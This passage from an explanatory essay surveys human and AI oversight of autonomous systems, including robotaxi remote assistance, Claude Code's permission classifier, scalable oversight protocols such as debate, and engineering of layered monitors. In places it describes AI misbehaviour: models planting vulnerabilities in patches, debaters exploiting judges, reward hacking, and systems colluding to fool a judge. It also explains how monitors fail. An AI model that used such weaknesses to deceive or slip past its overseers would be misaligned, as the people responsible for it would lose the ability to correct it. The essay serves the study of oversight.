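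*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives seven companies' answers to questions about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one company, and no federal standard limits the delay. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. All the companies gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

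An incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 casts doubt on that assurance. A Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out, the NTSB reports. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. A car may be able to refuse an instruction to drive into a wall, but it has little basis for rejecting an answer that it requested because its own perception was inconclusive.

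Another weakness is that requests for help can arrive faster than people can answer them. This happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion in some places.

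City officials gave a fuller account of the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. Its representatives declined to give the supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars. The company had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier, but those don't show how many people were available to San Francisco that evening.

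Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every half hour, the agents receive 100 requests a minute and the queue stays short. Now suppose 1,000 of those cars begin asking every five minutes. Requests rise to about 267 a minute, and after ten minutes nearly 1,300 cars are waiting, the last of which will wait about nine minutes. The staffing is adequate when cars run into trouble independently, but a common-cause failure such as a power cut overloads the agents because many planners need help at once.

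Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Some of the cars were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

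Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but it does so by having people confirm fewer decisions. This may well be right for a maneuver the cars had already completed 7,000 times, but the company would have no such record to rely on for a rarer problem.

### Approving what an agent does

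Software agents can usually wait for approval, so in principle people can check each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A careful person would also approve nearly every request if nearly every command were harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Finding out whether they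 were reading the requests required planting a dangerous one.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when reviewing permission requests. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which replaces most permission requests in auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

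The testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when the same cases are hard for both the testers and the classifier. Having these testers approve every command as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The results may not generalize far, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and the comparison counts only missed failures, not false alarms. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.

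Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that people read plans, but not that they are good at spotting danger in them, since a rejection may only mean that the user preferred another approach. A plan is about what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier, and the user sees one plan per task instead of dozens of requests.

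Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then gets the hard cases after a long stretch without practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That may work better than having them approve every action, if such changes are rare enough to stand out and the user has time to study them.

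### What European law asks of people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing and critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For most systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

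The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Road vehicles fall mainly under the EU's separate vehicle safety laws, so Article 14 wouldn't apply directly to the shuttle. Article 14 would probably cover the server-repair agent only if the agent were a safety component of critical infrastructure.

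Article 14 deals more with what overseers can do than with how well they do it. The operator in Tempe could see the road, override the car and stop it at any moment. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak defense if experienced radiologists still follow wrong advice about half the time. The article could become much more demanding if regulators took the word "effectively" to mean that a provider must measure how many failures its overseers catch.

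### Does a human overseer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, and the human checker takes the blame when it fails.

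The Tempe crash fits this criticism closely, although Uber was a company and not a government. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and risk assessment as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge the company in 2019. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was at fault for watching a television show instead of the road, but other people had decided to suppress the braking, disable the Volvo system and remove the second operator.

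People can improve some decisions. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But when people alone did better than AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. This evidence suggests that people should judge what a task is for, or whether an exception is fair, while programs should scan thousands of commands for a dangerous one.

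Authority and accountability are separate reasons for keeping people in charge, and neither requires anyone to watch the system constantly. During the power cut, someone at Waymo needed the authority to suspend the service, and afterwards the city's supervisors needed people they could question in public, because a classifier can't answer for its decisions at a hearing. These reasons support giving responsibility to managers who can change the design or take the fleet out of service, but they do little to justify holding a remote agent responsible for one wrong answer about a school bus.

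Green doesn't propose removing people either. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could review both before the system went into use. If a city applied the same rule to the shuttle, the company would have to show how quickly its remote staff can respond when half the fleet needs help at once, and what the shuttles do while they wait.

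## AI systems as overseers

People can't read every command that a software agent proposes or watch every shuttle in a fleet, so developers give some of this work to other AI systems. An AI overseer doesn't get bored, but its developers need reasons to trust it, and the models they trust most may be older and weaker than the planner. A weaker overseer may be unable to tell whether the planner's answer is right. Methods for supervising a stronger system with a weaker one are called scalable oversight.

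*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the oversight problem. The first, from 2016, is how to train AI well with limited human oversight. The second, from 2022, is how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A shuttle company with too few staff has the first problem even if its AI planner is no more capable than they are.

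An AI overseer can work during training or during operation. In training, its verdicts serve as rewards for the planner. It can take hours over each case, and one wrong verdict does little harm, but if it makes the same mistake consistently, the planner learns to exploit it. In operation, the overseer decides whether a particular action goes ahead. It may have very little time, and a single wrong approval can cause an accident.

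### How a weak judge can catch a strong liar

Suppose a powerful AI system reports the total of a million payments. A judge can look up any single payment but has no time to add them all. The judge asks for the totals of the first and second halves of the list, which must add up to the reported total. If the reported total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too. The judge picks one half, asks for the totals of its two halves, and continues. After 20 rounds only one payment is left, and the judge looks it up.

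Each answer limits what the system can say next, so a lie at the top has to reappear somewhere below. But the system can confine the lie to one half at each split, and a judge who picks halves at random then has about a one-in-a-million chance of following it all the way down.

Interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, can use algebra to expose a lie that would otherwise show up in only one place. The judge asks for a formula instead of a few numbers, then tests it at a random point. If the formula is a straight line, a wrong line matches the correct one at no more than one point, so a test at one of a million random points will miss the error at most one time in a million.

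The algebra works only if the judge knows every step of the calculation, so it fails when some steps depend on a person's opinion, such as whether a maneuver would frighten passengers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that researchers added a second AI system for this reason. The best-known theorem about proofs with one system doesn't carry over to calculations that consult a black box such as human judgment, but the corresponding theorem about two competing systems does. In the payments example, the second system tells the judge which half contains the lie.

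### A debate about a route

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two systems argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge picks a winner, and in training the winner earns the reward.

Suppose a dispatcher has to decide whether a shuttle can safely take Mill Road this evening at 10 meters per second. System A argues that it can. System B objects that the shuttle couldn't stop for someone on the crossing beyond the bend. A replies that the crossing comes into view 20 meters ahead, and the shuttle needs only 14.3 meters to stop. B accepts the 20 meters but points out that 14.3 meters is enough only on a dry road, and that on a wet road the shuttle needs 21.8. A agrees but maintains that the road is dry. B cites a moisture sensor at the bend. The dispatcher checks the sensor's reading and rules for whichever system it supports.

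The dispatcher never has to work out a stopping distance or study the rest of the route. If A had exaggerated the view, claiming it was 40 meters, B could have challenged that claim instead, and the dispatcher could have checked it on a map. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process in code review, where a dispute over a large software change comes down to which version of a library a company has installed.

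If the sensor shows a wet road, the dispatcher has a good reason to reject the route. A dry road shows only that B's objection was wrong, so to approve the route, the dispatcher also needs to be confident that B would have found a better objection if there had been one.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In theory, debate lets a fast judge settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Repeatedly halving a billion-step calculation leaves a single step after about 30 rounds. But the 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always tell which half contains the mistake.

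In a debate between AI systems, one debater may know that the other's argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Suppose debater A claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows debater B that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal the factors. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows that this is false for at least one range, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and no fast method for that is known. Whichever range B challenges, A can divide it again. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with debate.

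One earlier solution was to make A write out the whole argument in a form people can check, which gives up most of the savings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate instead. A, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims, but B, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. A then picks a subclaim and states whether B's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until human judgment settles the last one. A is rewarded only if it got the direction right, and the size of the reward depends on how wrong B was.

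Suppose one of A's ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. B gives each a 10% chance of being false. Any subclaim A picks is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only 0.1, or by 0.01 if A repeats the tactic. A gains almost nothing from these errors, and B's estimates still leave the whole claim in doubt.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to small doubts about its parts. If each subclaim has a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where a small ρ means a stable argument. In their example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and ρ is 4 if two-thirds of the studies do. The first version of the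 paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

Stability is a difficult condition for safety claims to meet. A route is safe only if every bend is safe, so if it has 200 bends and the possible mistakes never coincide, a 0.1% doubt about each bend adds up to a 20% doubt about the route. The doubt grows 200-fold, so ρ is 200. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is cautious but would keep many good routes closed. The amount of computation is also far from practical. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, the theorem's upper limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of about 170 billion.

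### Debates with human judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants. In debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

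Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When participants had to answer a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave no evidence that this was more than chance.

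In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges also assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Consultancy hurt judges who started with mainstream scientific views most, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, which suggests that a persuasive adviser can talk people out of a correct belief when nobody argues the other side.

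### Debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

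*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In the study, a strong model solved programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker judge marked the answer right or wrong. Judges were scored on how well they identified both right and wrong answers, so a judge that approved everything scored poorly. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, which has no critic, in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

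The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In those pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

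Debate between AI advisers may not suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers settle their differences step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to check than two clever arguments, but when both advisers are wrong in the same way, the judge has no disagreement to warn it.

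These experiments test whether debate helps judges reach better verdicts, but debate was originally meant to train better models. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of debate training. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback does. In reward hacking, a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted.

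### Chains of overseers

If an overseer can't supervise a much stronger system, it might supervise a slightly stronger one, which could then supervise the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how well this would work from four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. The paper measures general ability by Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games out of eleven.

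| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side from a transcript | The judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group | The overseers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | The attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The overseer | 9.4% |

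At this gap, the 51.7% for debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would score by picking a side at random. The figures for the other games are much lower, but a random player almost never wins those games. All four figures are calculated from curves fitted to single games, using the best number of steps for each game, rather than measured by running a chain.

The calculation shows that a chain could help if an overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Suppose that advantage is 400 points, and the overseer must supervise a system 800 points more capable than itself. In one step, its net disadvantage is 400 points and it succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer has a net advantage of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is 0.76⁴, or about 33%. Eight steps would lower this to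 27%, because there are more chances to fail. Without the initial 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, with a success rate of about 1%.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that failures in real oversight chains may depend on each other. Language models often share mistakes, so one model's blind spot may well recur in the next. The games are also simpler than real oversight, and the deceptive models were prompted to deceive. The models are now old, so the fitted curves are weak evidence about current systems. In the debate game, the researchers assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

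### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Three protocols from 2026 give more specific guarantees. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, deal with approving an agent's actions during operation. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of the options is always a safe baseline, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every action, and its penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for it and for the baseline. The system picks the action with the highest value of

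usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ is the current level of caution.

Suppose the server-repair agent can do nothing (usefulness 0, penalty 0), edit a settings file (usefulness 0.6, penalty 0.5) or delete a log (usefulness 0.9, penalty 3). It picks the option with the highest score, which is usefulness minus λ times the penalty. At λ = 0.1, it deletes the log, which scores 0.6, while editing the file scores 0.55. At λ = 0.2, deleting the log scores only 0.3, so the agent edits the file, which scores 0.5. From λ = 1.2 upward, neither action scores above 0, and the agent does nothing.

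After each action, the system checks whether harm occurred and adjusts λ. With a target of 5% harmful actions and the step size from one of the experiments, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate at or below one in 20. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires that the baseline is always harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline, and that the system finds out about harm afterwards.

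Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten overseers running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, each saw the patch and four random files. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the problems but let through a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases. With a 5% target, the system let through a vulnerability in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the safe baseline would have solved 12.0%, so the system recovered little of the lost usefulness.

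The method stayed close to its targets even with a single overseer, which makes sense because the guarantee comes from noticing harm after it happens. This also means that some harm has to happen first. In the example with the settings file, if no situation required more caution than λ = 1.2 and the system started at zero, the guarantee would allow five harmful actions on top of the 5%. That may be acceptable for faulty patches that programmers can undo, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

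### Rewinding the AI

An AI system that answers many questions can adjust each answer to fit the previous ones. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by restoring the system to a saved state before each question. Its answers then can't depend on the judge's other questions, so they are effectively fixed in advance, and random checks can expose inconsistencies. This protocol doesn't need a truthful system, whereas debate theory assumes that one of the two systems is truthful.

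The method needs a robust calculation, one whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgments behind it are wrong. A false result then requires many wrong judgments, so a random sample will probably include at least one of them. A true result always passes the check, while a false one passes a single run with probability at most one-third, however powerful the system is. The judge can lower that probability as far as they like by repeating the check. The system must also have no memory outside the saved state.

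Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier guessed the digit from six visible pixels, and the result was the majority vote over as many as 67 million guesses. The judge needed to check only 74 to 80 of them to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. About 31% of the guesses would have had to be wrong to change the vote, and the probability that 76 random checks would all miss them is 0.69⁷⁶, or about one in two trillion. At the largest sizes, producing the proof took about 60 times as long as the calculation. The researchers also point out that for a plain majority vote, the judge could have sampled guesses without any proof.

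The decision about Mill Road depends on a single moisture reading, so it isn't robust in this sense. One wrong value out of a thousand could change the answer, so the judge would have to check every one.

### Spot checks by a person

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the judge's job to a person who may make mistakes. In its example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. The organizer rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check adds a calculated amount of evidence, and the organizer accepts the claim when the total reaches a threshold set in advance.

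The chance of accepting a false claim stays below the chosen limit whatever the model answers, provided the organizer has a complete list of requirements, reliable records and a justified estimate of how often people carry out the checks correctly. Follow-up questions about anything suspicious are allowed as long as random checks continue.

The protocol can require many checks. With 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, a schedule that violates one requirement might pass a check of a randomly chosen requirement with probability 1 − 0.9/100 = 0.991. It takes 332 checks to bring its chance of passing all of them below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the violation just 1% of the time if the person's mistakes were independent. A flawless schedule would also have almost no chance of passing 332 checks if every human mistake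 led to rejection. The protocol works much better when each check can expose a large share of possible errors.

Nobody has yet tested the protocol with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 without following the protocol's rules for checks and evidence. When Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when Sonnet had been told it was facing a smaller model. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet tried to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its correct ones, so a judge that can't follow the subject may do worse than no judge.

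### What carries over to a moving vehicle

None of these protocols could replace the shuttle's braking monitor. A debate like those in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is 600 words long. A person reading 240 words a minute would need two and a half minutes to read it, and a shuttle moving at 10 meters per second would travel 1.5 kilometers in that time. Even if AI debaters took only one second per round, the shuttle would travel 30 meters during three rounds, more than twice the braking threshold. A single critique would be faster, but it would suit only decisions that can be made well in advance, such as whether to enter a tunnel. The braking monitor would have to keep the shuttle in the recovery region until the overseer reached a decision.

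Mistakes are also harder to undo on a road. A guarantee about the average rate of harm still permits some harm, and restoring an AI to a saved state doesn't undo an injury to a pedestrian. The method of Overman and Bayati needs a baseline that is always safe, but even stopping can be dangerous if the shuttle is in a junction. The company could count hard braking instead of crashes as harm, so that the system learns from near misses, but it would then have to show that preventing hard braking also prevents crashes.

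Debaters can settle a dispute only with evidence that somebody has. If a glass barrier blocks the road and the sensors can't detect it, B has no evidence to show the judge. B could still object that the road might be blocked, but the same objection would apply to every open road.

Debate is more promising when the evidence exists but nobody has noticed it. In the A340's fuel emergency, a critic assigned to dispute that the fuel was in order could have pointed to the nearly empty tank on the pilots' display, and the crew had hours to check. The shuttle company could likewise use debate to review routes, software updates and the monitor's own rules. It could also use debate to train the planner, which would add no delay on the road, though the planner would still need its monitor.

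The server-repair agent is a better fit because its commands can usually wait and many of the disputed facts are in files that a judge can open. If the agent can leave notes for itself on the server, the judge would have to restore the disk as well as the model to rewind it, since restoring the model alone wouldn't erase those notes.

### Use by AI companies

Commercial products already use AI overseers. Claude Code's classifier and Chrome's User Alignment Critic both judge an agent's proposed actions. Anthropic and Google describe them as checks on each action that involve neither a second system that argues the opposite case nor a series of questions designed to expose a lie.

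In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Companies may use methods they haven't described publicly, but the lack of documented cases is consistent with the experimental results, which are encouraging in some settings and poor in others.

Bodkin and colleagues document an informal kind of AI oversight, quoting a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another copy's output, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. A second copy can catch slips, but it probably shares many of the first one's blind spots.

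## Who monitors the monitor

When one copy of a language model reads another copy's output, someone still has to find out how well the second copy reads. The same is true of the shuttle's braking monitor and of the people in its control room. The Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, asked who would guard the guards. For an autonomous system, the argument has four premises:

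- A planner that can act dangerously needs a monitor.
- The monitor can fail too.
- Anything whose failure could lead to harm needs a monitor of its own.
- The second monitor can also fail, and so can every monitor after it.

If all four are true, no finite number of monitors is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this problem starts in ordinary engineering, when engineers who can't remove a fire risk add a suppression system and then have to consider what happens if it fails.

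The third premise is too strong. Engineers need to reach a target failure rate, not certainty, so they can stop adding monitors once they reach it. If each monitor independently missed 1% of the failures that reached it, three monitors in sequence would miss one in a million. But if one failure in 1,000 defeats every monitor of a given type, even fifty monitors of that type will miss at least one in 1,000. A chain of AI overseers built from similar models probably has a limit like this.

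Overcoming this limit requires a different type of check. Engineers and institutions mostly use four types: a final layer simple enough to verify, tests with known answers, monitors that check each other, and outsiders who can hold the operator to account.

### The last layer in a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant has control, limitation and shutdown systems, and the last of these is simple enough to verify. The limitation system can return the reactor to its normal range without stopping it, while the shutdown system stops it. Engineers build all three carefully, but only the shutdown system guarantees the level of safety that nuclear power requires.

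Suppose the control system lets the reactor stray ten times a year, and the limitation system corrects nine of those ten. The plant then needs the shutdown system once a year. If that system fails once in 10,000 attempts, the reactor goes unprotected about once in 10,000 years. In a cautious safety case, engineers ignore the limitation system and assume the shutdown system has to act all ten times, so the estimate becomes about once in 1,000 years. The limitation system is still worth having because it prevents nine emergency shutdowns a year, which are disruptive and expensive.

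The shutdown system can be the last layer because it has so little to do. It compares measurements such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits, and if one is out of range, it inserts the rods that stop the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a loss of power drops them in without another monitor having to detect it. A pressure gauge stuck at a normal reading is more dangerous, because that fault does not trigger a shutdown.

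Verification also lets engineers check the monitor before anyone relies on it. They can study a short program for months, and other teams can repeat their work. They can then assign a small probability to the monitor being imperfect, as in the earlier argument about possibly perfect monitors, and include it in the safety case without adding another component. They still have to trust the specification and the proof checker.

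The last layer also needs a safe state to bring the system to. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat. After the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

Finally, nothing may overrule the last layer. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, warn against letting the planner override the monitor by declaring an action safe. Engineers are tempted to allow this because simple monitors can be too restrictive. A monitor might, for example, keep a vehicle out of an alley that is only slightly wider than the vehicle. But if the shuttle's planner can cancel the brakes whenever it classifies an obstacle as a plastic bag, the planner becomes part of the trusted base. Koopman and colleagues suggest imagining a planner that knows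 every detail of the design and tries to cause as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, engineers have to build the planner to the same standard as the monitor.

Detecting some hazards on a city street requires learned perception. The last check for those hazards is therefore also learned, and engineers have to test it to find out how well it works.

### How often to test

A monitor that has to intervene once a year could be broken for months without anyone noticing. Suppose it breaks at a constant rate λ, and only a test, carried out every T hours, reveals the fault. At time t after a test, the probability that the monitor is broken is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. This rises from 0 to λT over the interval, so the average is about

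λT/2.

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours) give an average failure probability of 0.0044, and monthly tests (T = 730) give 0.00037. If the shuttle's planner fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours, about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would get through because the monitor was broken with yearly tests, and about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ with monthly tests.

The formula also shows why checking a monitor can be less demanding than monitoring the planner. The braking monitor has a fraction of a second to act, but the mechanic who tests it only has to find a fault before the planner's next dangerous failure, which is probably months away.

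But the formula assumes that the test finds every fault. If the test can find only a share c of the faults, and the rest stay hidden for the monitor's whole life L, the average becomes

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

For a monthly test that finds 90% of faults in a monitor that stays in service for ten years, this is 0.0047, slightly worse than a complete test once a year. Testing every day would hardly help, because 0.0044 of the total comes from faults that the test can't find. The formula also leaves out design faults, which are present from the first day.

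Tests can also introduce faults. When the Three Mile Island accident began in 1979, valves on the reactor's backup water supply were closed, probably because workers had not reopened them after a test two days earlier.

### Questions for an engine computer

Cars use a much faster kind of test. With an electronic throttle, no cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine, so a computer fault could make the car speed up by itself. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's blog post, Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen found that their safeguards were nearly the same and agreed on a standard one, called E-Gas. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) dates its use in electronic throttle systems to the 1990s.

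E-Gas has three levels, and Texas Instruments (2023) recommends the same structure for other machines where it suits the application. Level 1 controls the engine. Level 2, the monitor, calculates the most torque that the pedal position could justify and compares it with the torque the engine is producing. These two levels often share a processor, so one processor fault could disable both.

Level 3 is a separate chip that tests the processor. It sends the processor a number, and the processor must run calculations that use the same kinds of instructions as the monitor, combine the result with a record of which program steps ran, and reply within a set time. The chip checks the reply against the correct answer, which it already has. After several wrong or badly timed replies, it cuts power to the throttle, and a spring moves the throttle to a nearly closed position.

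A simpler design would only require the processor to send a regular signal, or heartbeat. Koopman and colleagues point out that a timer can keep producing a heartbeat after much of the software has crashed. A faulty processor is less likely to answer questions correctly by accident. If there are 16 possible questions, each with a different answer, a processor that always sends the same reply will be right once in 16 times, and three times in a row only once in 4,096.

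Correct answers show that the processor can still calculate, but not that the torque limit in Level 2 is right. Similarly, a planner that passes a health check is at best working as designed, and Koopman and colleagues note that the design itself may be unsafe.

The processor also checks the chip by occasionally sending it a wrong answer on purpose to see whether it counts the error. Either one can close the throttle on its own. This works without identifying which one is faulty because closing the throttle is nearly always safe. Großmann and colleagues ask whether newer chips with built-in, safety-certified checks could replace the three levels.

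### A restaurant owner's answer

A paid human monitor poses a different problem because they may be able to check but choose not to. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives the monitor a reason to check. Rahman's 2010 working version introduces the contract with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to count the money in the till each night and report whether it matches the bills.

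Ann has no time to count the money herself. If she pays Bob a bonus for one result, whether a mismatch or a match, he can report that result every night without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports a match.

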